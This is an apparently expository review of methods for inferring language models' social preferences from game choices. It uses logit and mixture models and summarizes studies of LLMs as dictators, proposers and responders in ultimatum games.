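An AI agent's choices can vary from run to run, so researchers have to infer its preferences from how often it makes each choice. Economists do this with a random-utility model, which separates preference from noise. Fitting the model gives estimates of how much weight the agent puts on the other player's payoff and how consistently it acts on that weight.

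### From frequencies to a weight

The researcher starts with a set of menus, each listing two or more pairs of payoffs, and a utility function such as the linear one, U = x + b·y. For a menu with options A and B, the logit formula gives the probability of choosing A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[U(A) − U(B)]))

As in the quantal response model, a higher precision μ means the agent takes the better option more reliably.

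Suppose a language model can pay $1 to give another player $5, and does so in 70 of 100 separate runs. When the same gift costs $3, it gives in 20 of 100. Under the logit formula, the log-odds of giving, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal μ times the difference in utility:

- μ(5b − 1) = ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85
- μ(5b − 3) = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2μ = 2.23, so μ is about 1.12 and b about 0.35. With 100 runs per menu, the 95% interval for b runs from about 0.29 to 0.41.

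With more menus than parameters, no values will match every frequency exactly. The researcher then looks for the values of b and μ that maximize the likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities that the formula assigns to the observed choices. A Bayesian researcher multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution and reports a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Extra menus also test the utility function. The values above predict that the model will give about 43 times in 100 when the gift costs $2. If it gives 80 times, either the linear function is wrong or the model has misread the menu.

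With some language models, researchers can read the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so they don't need to sample one-word answers repeatedly. Buchanan and Foster estimated attitudes to risk from such probabilities, as Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts note in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026). When replies are sampled, the estimate of μ depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. If the reply is a single token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, so μ doubles and b stays the same. There is no such simple rule for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

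### Ten open-weight models as dictators

In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) applied this method to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All ten were available by 2025, and the researchers left out proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

In this version of the dictator game, unlike the usual one, the recipient may reject the offer. If the recipient rejects it, the dictator keeps the whole pot, so a selfish dictator still offers zero. Each model made about 120 offers under three wordings. In the first-person version, the model divides a pot with the user. In the third-person version, it reads about players A and B and is told that it is player A. In the adviser version, it helps player A, and the prompt adds that A aims to get as many points as possible.

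As a check, the models also played a "pie game" in which the other player chooses which share to take. An equal split is then both the selfish choice and the fair one, and the models did offer close to half.

The table gives approximate average offers in the dictator game when the prompt did not ask for reasons, and the fitted Fehr–Schmidt weights. Cook and colleagues swap Fehr and Schmidt's α and β and report logarithms, so the table converts their figures to the usual labels and scale.

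| Model | Offer as adviser | Offer in first person | Offer as player A | Guilt β | Envy α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none | none |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.81 | 1.66 |
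| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.63 | 1.72 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.68 | 1.10 |

Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers never varied. For human players, Cook and colleagues take averages of about 0.42 and 0.49 from a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. They do not say whether they swapped the labels on these figures, but the two are too close for it to matter. Every weight in the table except Maverick's guilt weight is well above both averages, and Cook and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are.

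The models' choices provide too little information to measure their guilt weights. Eight of the nine models with estimates have weights above 1, which, taken literally, means they would throw money away to narrow a lead. None of them had the chance to do so, because they were dividing a fixed pot, in which every dollar one player gives up goes to the other.

An agent's offers are not enough to determine all three parameters, α, β and μ. For a pot of size 1, offering half rather than a smaller share s raises utility by (2β − 1)(0.5 − s), and offering half rather than a larger share raises it by (1 + 2α)(s − 0.5). The choice probabilities therefore depend only on the two products μ(2β − 1) and μ(1 + 2α). The published values for OLMo 2 are β = 3.68, α = 1.10 and μ = 2.7, but an agent with β = 1.5, no envy (α = 0) and μ = 8.6 would make every offer with the same probability. The small standard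 errors in the paper do not reflect this ambiguity.

The data can still show whether β is above or below one half, which determines whether a dictator prefers an equal split. By this test, most of the models are above the human averages, at least under some wordings. The published weights for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43%, which matches its behaviour as player A. In the first-person version it offered about 16%, which would put β below one half. Depending on the prompt, the model would therefore seem either more or less averse to being ahead than the average person.

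The differences between wordings also give some evidence about motive. Near-zero offers from the adviser are weak evidence of selfishness, since the prompt instructed the model to maximise A's points. In the first-person version, the recipient is the user, so a model trained to please users should be most generous there. Maverick and Phi 4 fit that pattern, but both Mistral Small models offered the user much less than they offered a fictional player B.

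Cook and colleagues regard the preferences as consistent because the size of the pot hardly affected the share offered. This rules out some erratic behaviour, but an agent that always split the pot evenly would produce the same result without trading off its own money against someone else's. To detect a trade-off, the researcher has to vary the price of giving, as in the worked example.

### Masks, personas and control vectors

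Cook and colleagues then tried to change the offers in three ways. One, which they call prompt masking, kept the payoff structure of the dictator game but changed the story. In one version, a currency trader can sell a position to an institutional buyer at a discount, and gets the full price if the buyer declines. In others, someone sells leftover yen to a best friend or an acquaintance, or a landlord cuts a tenant's rent.

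Offers usually fell when the game was disguised as a story. Both Llama 4 models dropped to zero in the currency stories, and in one of the two rent versions the average for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 fell from more than half to about 6%. But Phi 4 still offered an acquaintance about half the value of the yen, and Gemma 3's offers rose from zero to about 13% in the rent stories. The stories hide the famous game, but they also change who the recipient is and what counts as normal conduct. A discount for an institution is hardly a gift, and a landlord might cut the rent to keep a good tenant. In one of the rent prompts, the tenant has to guess what the landlord will offer, which measures an expectation rather than a preference.

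Personas had less effect. The researchers took 60 fictional people from a data set that NVIDIA built to resemble the American population, and asked each model to answer as one of them. Differences between personas explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% for each of the six other models in that analysis. The models mostly kept their preference for fairness and rephrased their reasons. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45% and justified the offer by her professional values.

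The third method changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Cook and colleagues recorded these numbers for pairs of prompts that differed in only a few words, such as "a rationally optimizing agent" and "a fair and equitable agent". They used the difference between the recordings to compute a control vector, and added multiples of it to the layers' outputs while the model answered. Pushing the model towards self-interest moved dictator offers towards zero in the four models they show, and pushing the other way moved offers towards half. Even Gemma 3 made egalitarian offers when the push was extreme.

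The vector was built from the currency-trading story, so its effect on the plain dictator game suggests that the model represents something common to both tasks. The vector may represent regard for others, but it could equally represent obedience to the word "fair", since either would change the offers in the same way.

Steering was less reliable in a task with several periods. The models played an unemployed worker who receives a wage offer each day and must either accept it permanently or wait for a better one. The researchers used the lowest wage a model accepted to calculate its discount factor, the value it places on a dollar in the next period relative to a dollar now. The averages ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and estimates for the same model and wording typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. A control vector changed Phi 4's patience over a wide range but had no effect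 on Gemma 3's.

In alternating-offer bargaining, an impatient responder accepts poor offers to avoid waiting and so looks generous. Researchers therefore have to estimate patience and altruism together, and patience appears to be less stable than altruism.

Before fitting a discount factor, Cook and colleagues checked that each model had a threshold by comparing a rule that switches from mostly rejecting to mostly accepting at some wage with a rule that accepts at the same rate at every wage. Mistral v0.3 usually failed this check because it accepted almost any wage. The same check would suit a responder in the ultimatum game, because an estimate of its envy or spite is meaningful only if it rejects less often as offers rise.

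### Estimating preferences and mistakes together

The logit formula makes costly mistakes rare, but some errors have nothing to do with payoffs. A model may lose track of the question or attach the wrong label to its answer. Researchers allow for this with a lapse rate ε, the probability that the agent picks at random from the n available options:

P = (1 − ε) × (logit probability) + ε/n

Estimates that don't account for lapses, where the agent chooses at random, can show spite where none exists. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to destroy $5 of another player's money, and does so in 5% of runs. If it picks randomly between the two options in 10% of runs, lapses alone would produce that 5%.

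Abels and colleagues estimate precision and lapses jointly with preferences. They also include three other departures from perfect play: discounting the future, looking only one round ahead, and repeating the previous move. Their utility function has weights for money, the gap between the players, and an environmental outcome. A separate altruism parameter splits the money weight between the agent and its partner, from 0 (all to the agent) to 1 (all to the partner).

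The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three social dilemmas lasting up to five rounds. In the first, contributing to a common fund costs the contributor money but raises the total. In the second, the players risk a loss if together they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. None of these is a bargaining game, and both players move at the same time. The partner was a script, and the prompt described its rule, so the model did not have to predict what the partner would do. The researchers drew 500 scenarios for each game and ran 100 of them ten times to measure how much the choices varied.

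They also gave the models fifteen sets of one-off choices, most of them adapted from tests used on people, and fitted the same utility function to the answers. Without any instructions about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own money and the other person's in the tests. In the games, the altruism parameter was close to zero for every model. Leaving inequality aside, these results correspond to a linear weight b of about 1 in the tests and about 0 in the games. A researcher who relied on the tests would expect the models to value a stranger's dollar as much as their own in the games.

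The gap persisted in the final round, when the models had no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning cannot fully explain it. The gap may be partly because models care less about the partner in the games, who is described as following a stated rule, than about the passive person described in the tests. The games also involve more competing objectives. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of objectives separately from how the outcomes are presented.

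Instructions had a strong effect in both settings. In the games, models instructed to care only about themselves had an average altruism estimate of 0.05, compared with 0.93 for those instructed to care only about the partner's money. The estimates matched intermediate instructions less closely. In scenarios not used to fit it, the combined model also predicted choices better than a version that fitted preferences but assumed almost error-free play. Estimates from one game usually predicted choices in another at least as well as predictions based on the instructions and an assumption of optimal play. These results support the method better than a close fit to a single game would, because a flexible formula can match almost any one set of choices.

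The model cannot fully represent spite. Its altruism parameter cannot fall below zero, so an agent that would pay to lower its partner's payoff may appear merely selfish. The inequality term can express a wish to widen a lead or to pull down a richer partner, but not a steady negative weight on the partner's money. The near-zero estimates in the games therefore do not rule out mild spite. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that estimating preferences and errors jointly does not guarantee a unique way to separate them. A low contribution may come from indifference to the partner or from failing to look ahead, and some data will fit both explanations.

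### Several types in one population

A single set of parameters describes an average agent, which may not resemble any actual agent. Suppose a group of responders rejects a certain offer half the time. Each responder may reject it with probability one half, or half of them may always reject it and the rest never. Both cases produce the same overall rejection rate, but repeated choices by the same responders can distinguish them. If every responder faces the offer four times, only about 12.5% will make the same choice all four times in the first case, compared with all of them in the second.

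A finite mixture model uses this information. The researcher chooses a number of types, K, and gives each type its own parameters and an unknown share π of the population. The likelihood of one person's choices is a weighted sum:

L = π₁ × P(all choices | type 1) + … + πₖ × P(all choices | type K)

The fitting procedure finds the parameters and shares that make everyone's choices most probable, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to each type. Levine, by contrast, fixed his shares in advance by assuming that each demand came from one type. Adding types always improves the fit, so researchers penalise extra parameters when deciding how many types to keep.

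The three-type model of ultimatum rejections by Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe is a mixture of this kind. It uses data from van Leeuwen and Alger, who estimated that a single representative person dislikes being behind, does not mind being ahead and has some moral concern. That average hides the two types that the model predicts will reject low offers. These types have similar levels of moral concern but different social preferences, and only one of them is generous in the dictator game.

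Researchers who fit a mixture of types to a language model's choices can mistake the effects of prompts for differences between types. Llama 4 Scout's dictator offers cluster near zero, mainly under the adviser prompt, and near half, mainly under the other two wordings. A two-type mixture would fit these offers very well, but the two types would mainly reflect the prompts. Separate runs also share no memory, so researchers cannot compare four choices made by the same individual. A mixture makes more sense across different models or personas, or across long conversations in which the same model makes several choices.

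### Learning another player's weight during play

Like a researcher, a player in a bargaining game has to work out what an opponent cares about from its moves, but the player must do this during the game, as it sees each move. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, modelled how people do this. In their model, an observer begins with a probability distribution over another person's preference weights. After each choice, the observer multiplies the probability of each possible weight by the logit probability that someone with that weight would have made the choice, then rescales the results to add up to one.

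Suppose an observer thinks that μ is 1 and that an opponent is equally likely to have b = 0 or b = 0.5. The opponent then pays $1 to give someone $5. An agent with b = 0.5 would do this 82% of the time and a selfish one (b = 0) 27% of the time, so the probability that the opponent has b = 0.5 rises from 50% to 75%. A second gift on the same terms raises it to 90%. If μ were 0.2, the first gift would raise it only to 56%, because a selfish agent that chose this carelessly would give almost as often as one with b = 0.5.

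Stanley and colleagues checked the procedure on 945 simulated pairs. After 24 rounds, the correlation between the observers' estimates and the true altruism weights was 0.89. Near the end of play it was about 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the most erratic.

Their games were dictator games with two options, in which each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5. When a dictator divides a fixed pot, helping the other player is the same as reducing the gap between their payoffs. In these games the total varies from game to game, so the two motives can be distinguished. Randomly drawn payoffs would resolve much of the ambiguity in the Fehr–Schmidt estimates for language models.

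In experiments with people, the Bayesian model predicted participants' guesses about one another better than non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than over 15,000 models that sort others into types. This suggests that people see motives as a matter of degree, not as the distinct types in Levine's model. Participants gave their own payoff about nine times the weight of a stranger's. They disliked being ahead more than being behind, which reverses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption, but they expected other people to dislike being behind more.

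The participants alternated between choosing and predicting, which let the researchers estimate preferences and beliefs separately. Bargaining studies need to do the same. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player 0. A second mover who answers cooperation with cooperation gives up 2 to give the other player 3, which requires a linear weight above two-thirds on the other player's payoff. This choice doesn't depend on beliefs, because the second mover already knows the first move. The first mover's choice does. If she is selfish and expects defection to be met with defection, she will cooperate when she thinks the chance of cooperation in return is more than one in three. A researcher who asks a language model to play both roles,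 and to predict the second mover's reply, can tell whether it cooperates as first mover because it puts weight on the other player's payoff or because it expects cooperation in return.

To learn from ultimatum offers how much weight its opponent puts on the other player's payoff, an AI agent would also have to estimate the opponent's fear of rejection. Otherwise, it would mistake every cautious offer for an altruistic one.

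### Recognition, misreading and wording

Language models' training data includes text about these games. When Cook and colleagues asked for reasons, the responses often mentioned game theory and past experiments, and many immediately identified the job-search task as a well-known model from economics. The researchers compare a language model that responds this way to an economics student who reproduces textbook answers. They did not try to separate the effects of this knowledge from those of preference.

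Recognising a game can push a model's choices in different directions, because the literature contains both the selfish solution and evidence that people reject it. Gemma 3 appealed to rational self-interest and offered nothing, while Phi 4 cited typical human behaviour and offered close to half. Some researchers therefore use unfamiliar games or disguise familiar ones. Gui and Toubia, whose work Cook and colleagues discuss, argue instead for telling the model what the experiment varies, since a model that is not told may make its own assumptions. Using random payoffs may be simpler, because the model then has no textbook answer to recall.

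Estimates of an agent's preferences can be less reliable when it half-recognises a game than when the game is unfamiliar. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% in the dictator game by noting that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is a reason to be generous in the ultimatum game, but in this game a rejection would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot. Gemma 3 also treated acceptance as important when it wrote that it was betting on it. The fitted utility function doesn't account for fear of rejection, so it counts Phi 4's caution as guilt about being ahead. Written reasons may not reveal what produced a choice, but asking agents directly who gets what after a rejection would catch this kind of misreading before fitting.

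The wording of a question and the order of its options cause subtler errors. Abels and colleagues cite several studies in which one or the other changed a model's choices, but they used only one wording for each game themselves. Researchers can remove an order effect by asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds. If a model picks the generous option 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, 0.49, corresponds to choosing it about 62% of the time with no advantage from position.

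Sampling more replies to the same prompts does not help with any of these problems. Cook and colleagues collected about 25,000 replies per model in their persona experiment, enough to make the sampling error tiny, but that error measures only the uncertainty about how the model responds to those prompts. To learn about other prompts, a researcher has to write many versions and treat each version as one observation.

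The same caution applies to comparisons with people. A thousand replies from one model are more like a thousand decisions by one person than a survey of a thousand people. Even a study of ten models has a sample of only ten, and several of those are closely related models from the same developer.

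## Offers and rejections by language models in the ultimatum game

Researchers have tested language models as proposers and responders in the ultimatum game since 2022. A generous offer from a model, as from a person, may reflect altruism or an attempt to avoid rejection.

### The first experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) had models play a responder who is offered between $0 and $10 of a $10 total. The most capable model accepted low offers less often than higher ones, as people do. Smaller models accepted fair and unfair offers at the same rate, so they were probably not reacting to the payoffs.

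Johnson and Obradovich (2023), in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, dealt with this problem by adding a task with no second player. In December 2022 they asked four OpenAI models how many tokens (credits for the company's services) they wanted for themselves. Text-davinci-003 took the maximum in 92% of trials, while the other three did so in fewer than 20%. In the dictator game, text-davinci-003 shared a median of 30%, and it gave more to other AI models than to the human experimenter. The others usually gave 1% or less, most often a single token, the lowest number the prompt suggested. Johnson and Obradovich therefore based their conclusions about altruism on text-davinci-003 alone.

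In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) paired copies of GPT-4 for five rounds of the ultimatum game, with $100 to divide in each round. The prompt gave each copy either "fairness concern" or "selfishness" as a trait. Selfish proposers offered about $30 on average and fair ones about $40. Fair responders rejected 17.8% of the selfish proposers' offers, and selfish responders rejected 5.0%. At least some of these rejections were tactical rather than spiteful. Rejections peaked in the third round, when responders often wrote that refusing would bring better offers later. Selfish proposers did raise their offers by $5 or $6 after a rejection.

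Since then, researchers have gone from testing one or two models to comparing several, and some newer models play much closer to the selfish solution. In Guo's study, GPT-4 offered about 30% even when instructed to be selfish. In 2026, GPT-5 mini offered an average of 7.5% without that instruction, although in a one-shot game.

### Offers from six models

That figure comes from *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), which tested six models with pies of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. In half the proposer prompts, the model divides money between itself and a responder, and in the rest it advises a user who has to make the offer. The responder is either a person or another AI model. The prompts assign no personality and end with the question of how much to propose and why. The model answers with a short rationale and two amounts, one to "keep" and one to "distribute".

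The models answered each prompt 50 to 100 times, starting afresh each time. Araujo and Uhlig discarded incomplete answers and those in which the two amounts did not add up to the pie. The table shows offers as a percentage of the pie. The first column is the average over all prompts. The other columns show the change from a $10 pie to a $10,000 pie, based on equations that Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the offers, with values cut off at 0% and 100%.

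| Model | Average offer | For itself, to an AI | For itself, to a person | As adviser, to an AI | As adviser, to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (32B distilled) | 33 | 54 → 6 | 50 → 50 | 10 → 10 | 49 → 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 50 → 5 | 11 → 29 | 0 → 86 | 0 → 7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 9 → 6 | 17 → 19 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 68 → 32 | 81 → 84 | 100 → 0 | 85 → 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 92 → 100 | 100 → 32 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 34 |
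| Mistral 7B | 62 | 57 → 48 | 78 → 57 | 70 → 54 | 70 → 54 |

The equations explain 84% to 94% of the variation for DeepSeek, Gemma and the two Llama models, but only 29% for GPT-5 mini and 14% for Mistral. They also assume that offers change by the same amount each time the pie grows tenfold, so the figures for single conditions are approximate.

Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of behaviour. In "Spock mode", a model keeps nearly everything as proposer and accepts nearly anything as responder. In "human mode", it favours fair splits and rejects low offers. In "altruistic mode", it gives away considerably more than half. GPT-5 mini is consistently close to Spock mode, but most of the models switch between modes. Llama 3.3 gave another AI almost the whole sum when it played for itself, but advised users splitting $10 with an AI to offer it about 7%.

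A selfish proposer whose opponent accepts any positive amount should offer as little as possible, whatever the size of the pie. Araujo and Uhlig conclude that models generally move closer to this benchmark as the pie grows. On average, a tenfold increase lowered the share offered by 13 percentage points for Llama 3.2, 9 for Llama 3.3 and about 5 for DeepSeek and Mistral. It made no difference to GPT-5 mini and raised Gemma's offers by 6 points. Almost all of DeepSeek's decline came from the prompts in which it played for itself against another AI. Gemma became much less generous in that condition but much more generous when advising a user who faced an AI. The models had no money at stake, so the pattern shows how they react to larger numbers in a prompt.

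Replacing the AI responder with a person raised the average offer by 27 points for DeepSeek, 13 for Llama 3.2 and about 7 for GPT-5 mini and Mistral. Gemma's average offer fell by 24 points, and Llama 3.3's hardly changed. The increases may reflect more regard for people than for software, but a selfish proposer could also raise its offer because people reject low ones.

### Minimum shares and forgone payoffs

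Araujo and Uhlig asked each model for the lowest share of the pie it would accept as responder. The next table shows each model's average answer and the share of the best possible payoff it gave up as proposer.

| Model | Lowest acceptable share | Forgone for itself: AI / person | Forgone as adviser: AI / person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 16% | 28% / no estimate | 100% / 31% |
| Gemma 3 | 12% | 65% / 80% | 86% / 100% |
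| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 8% / 60% | 96% / 92% |
| Llama 3.2 | 36% | 47% / 77% | 56% / no estimate |
| Llama 3.3 | 10% | 96% / 97% | 50% / 83% |
| Mistral | 47% | 11% / 65% | 45% / 58% |

GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, whatever the size of the pie. The smallest share Mistral would accept was usually about half, but its answers varied widely. Llama 3.2's minimum was also half when it answered for a user. When it played for itself against another AI, its minimum fell from about 23% of a $10 pie to nothing as the pie grew. In the same condition, Llama 3.3's minimum rose from 2% of a $10 pie to about 53% of a $10,000 pie. The averages for DeepSeek and Llama 3.2 are less reliable because only 710 and 597 of their answers were usable, while the other three open-weight models each had over 1,350. All these minimums are stated policies rather than rejections of actual offers.

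Araujo and Uhlig calculate the forgone payoff by assuming that a human responder accepts any offer of at least 25% and rejects anything lower. For an AI responder, they use the proposing model's own average minimum acceptable offer. If the minimum is 25%, the best payoff is 75% of the pie. A proposer who offers half keeps 50% and forgoes a third of that best payoff, while one who offers 20% gets nothing and forgoes all of it.

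The measure therefore counts generous and stingy offers as the same kind of failure. Llama 3.3 forgoes 97% against people because its offers are so generous. Gemma's advice forgoes 100% against people because the offers it recommends are too low. GPT-5 mini's advice forgoes 96% against an AI, apparently because it recommends offering slightly less than the average minimum acceptable offer, which is only about 1% of the pie. Araujo and Uhlig read the losses, which are usually larger against people, as possible evidence that training has made models too accommodating. For Gemma and GPT-5 mini, however, the losses against people come mostly from offers that are too low.

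The 25% threshold also makes equal splits look wasteful. In the data that Levine took from Roth and colleagues, all responders accepted an equal split, 82% accepted offers of about 40% of the pie, and 65% accepted about 30%. A selfish proposer splitting $10 with those people would average $5.00 by offering half, $4.92 by offering $4 and $4.55 by offering $3. DeepSeek's advice to offer people about half would therefore have earned a selfish user the most of the three, but on Araujo and Uhlig's measure it forgoes 31%.

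Human proposers may also offer more than the amount that would maximise their earnings. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) cites an analysis by Lin and Sunder in which 60% of proposers did so. It concludes from earlier research that both self-interest and a concern for fairness or altruism motivate high offers.

### Why offer more than half?

An offer above half is hard to explain with any of the usual formulas. If the responder is sure to accept a share s, a proposer with linear weight b has utility 1 − s + b·s. This rises with s only if b is above 1, which Levine's model rules out. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, a proposer who offers more than half loses money and also ends up with less than the responder. Regard for the other player can therefore explain these offers only if the language model values the other player's dollar more than its own. That is possible,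 since a language model has no use for dollars, but such a model should also accept every offer as a responder. Instead, the two most generous proposers on average, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, were also the most demanding responders. Mistral's average minimum of 47% implies a linear weight of about −0.88.

Many of the offers also come from prompts in which the model advises a user. When the model recommends that the user give away $9 out of $10, it gives up no money of its own, even hypothetically, so the recommendation is not altruism in the sense used here.

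Araujo and Uhlig found that the models' rationales for very generous offers usually described rejection as the main risk and a larger offer as a way to reduce it. One Mistral rationale recommends keeping $1 and giving an AI responder $9 to maximise the chance of a payoff above zero. Araujo and Uhlig acknowledge that these written reasons may not be what produced the offers. But caution about rejection would explain how Mistral can be both generous and demanding, because a proposer that expects responders to demand about half has reason to offer more than half in case they demand slightly more.

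However, caution justifies the larger offers only if the proposer thinks an equal split is very likely to be rejected. Even if an offer of 92% is sure to be accepted, it leaves the proposer only 8%, so it beats an equal split only if the responder would accept half less than 16% of the time. The cut-off is 64% for an offer of 68%, and 86% for an offer of 57%. Caution could justify Mistral's smaller offers against copies of itself, but not Llama 3.3's offers of nearly the whole pie when the pie was $10, since the minimum Llama 3.3 would accept in that condition was about 2%.

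A related explanation is that the models misunderstand the game. Some rationales describe it as zero-sum, although a rejection leaves both players worse off, or recommend tit-for-tat, although there is only one round. Araujo and Uhlig also object to rationales that describe a very generous split as a Nash equilibrium, but such a split can be one. If the responder plans to reject anything below 90%, the proposer does best to offer 90%, and the responder can't gain by changing that plan. Backward induction rules out this equilibrium because the responder's threat to reject lower offers is not credible.

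Araujo and Uhlig suspect that politeness learnt in training is the deeper cause. The Becker Friedman Institute, which published their paper, calls this explanation likely in its summary. Developers train models on human ratings to make them helpful and agreeable, but Araujo and Uhlig did not compare any model before and after such training. GPT-5 mini is also a trained assistant, yet it offers very little. Llama 3.3 gives another AI everything but advises people to offer almost nothing. Politeness alone could explain this difference only if the training affects just what the model does on its own behalf.

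The wording of the prompt may also have confused some models. It gives the player $10 "to distribute" between the two sides, but the answer form uses "distribute" to mean only the responder's share. A model that takes the word in the same sense both times would enter $10 under "distribute" and $0 under "keep". Because these add up to $10, the answer would pass the consistency check and count as an offer of the full amount. Some of the offers near 100% could be mistakes of this kind. Mistral's $9 offer was not, because the split is spelled out in its rationale.

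The dictator game would be the most useful comparison, because the recipient cannot reject the offer. If a model still gives away more than half, the reason must be regard for the recipient, politeness or misunderstanding. Telling these apart requires further checks, such as asking the model who gets what or testing a version from before the politeness training.

Araujo and Uhlig did not run a dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable prompts, which define a single number x as the amount given to the other player out of $100. The ultimatum prompt adds a player who can reject the proposal. One dictator prompt turns each dollar given into $4 for the recipient, which tests whether giving responds to its price. Running such prompts on the six models above would show how much of their generosity depends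 on the threat of rejection, and would avoid the confusion over "distribute".

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) uses another version of the ultimatum game, in which a responder who rejects an offer loses their own share but the proposer keeps theirs. The wording stays close to that of the ordinary game, but a selfish proposer no longer has any reason to be generous.

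### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

In other experiments, researchers tell the model what sort of player to be. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) made each proposer and responder greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, a distilled DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B with five styles of reasoning. They ran ten games for each combination of model, pairing and reasoning style, or 2,700 in all.

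Unlike the usual ultimatum game, this game lets the same proposer make another offer after a rejection, for up to five rounds. The $10 pie does not shrink between rounds, so rejecting an offer in the first four rounds costs the responder nothing if a later offer is at least as good. These rejections are bargaining moves and cannot show spite in the way a one-shot rejection might.

The agents usually described their opening offers in terms that matched their instructions. Greedy proposers chose a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, fair proposers a fair one in 848 of 900, and selfless proposers a generous one in 740 of 899. Pairs of fair agents always reached a deal, and pairs of greedy agents did so in 93.7% of games.

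Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to demand at least 70% of the pie and a selfless one to keep at most 30%. Greedy proposers ended up with only 60% to 64% on average. They suggest that cooperative training may hold the models back from acting on extreme instructions, but the final share also depends on how hard the responder bargains. In their opening demands, greedy proposers missed the expected range by only about 62 cents more than fair proposers missed an equal split, after controlling for model and reasoning style. The expected ranges are also rules of thumb from earlier literature, not measurements of people instructed to be greedy.

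Asking the agents to reason about their own or the other player's beliefs and intentions seemed to bring their play closer to human norms. The gains were small, and most did not hold in a second analysis that accounted for similarities between games in the same setting. The original version of the paper also reported that greedy proposers came closer to the human norm when they departed from greedy strategies. Yadav and colleagues corrected this result in October 2026 because it relied on comparisons with combinations of belief and strategy that never occurred in the data.

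Yadav and colleagues also ran a smaller test on four newer models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Opus 4.8. The results are rough because each condition had only ten games. When both agents were greedy, GPT-5.2 proposers averaged 47% to 48% of the pie. As a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 split the pie equally with fair and greedy responders but took 89% to 90% against selfless ones. As a selfless proposer, it kept nothing in several conditions.

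Claude's results may reflect the responders' behavior as much as the proposer's. If a greedy proposer has no information about the responder's type, its first demand should be about the same in every pairing. The gap between 50% and 90% would then come from later rounds, in which fair and greedy responders hold out for half and selfless ones accept less. GPT-5.4 nano's failures look more like confusion. Without added reasoning, its selfless proposers reached a deal with greedy responders in only 30% of games, even though a greedy responder would gain by accepting a generous offer.

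Published ultimatum results do not yet seem to include any models released in the second half of 2026.

These experiments mainly measure how a model acts out an instruction. Every agent was given a belief to follow, and there was no neutral condition for comparison. Guo's experiment has the same gap, since both of its traits came from the prompt. A model's disposition could still show up as resistance to instructions. If a model moved easily from its uninstructed behaviour towards selflessness but hardly at all towards greed, that would be some evidence of a built-in regard for others. Both experiments would need a neutral condition to test this.

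### Sadness and disgust

People who feel sad reject more unfair offers than people in a happy or neutral mood, and disgust has a similar effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested whether the same holds for Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 language models. It used pies from $5 to $15 and every whole-dollar offer below half, for a total of 47 offers. The prompts described the offers in neutral language, and some also told the model to maximise the payoff.

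Tak and colleagues induced emotions either by placing an emotional persona or short story in the prompt or by adding an emotion vector to the model's internal calculations, much like the control vectors of Cook and colleagues. Qwen3-4B, the main model, rejected more unfair offers under both sadness and disgust. Most of the other models did too, but the version of Olmo 3 without step-by-step reasoning showed a weaker or opposite effect. The effects are reported as standardised differences from neutral play, which allows comparison with the study's other tasks but does not show what percentage of offers a model rejects under induced sadness.

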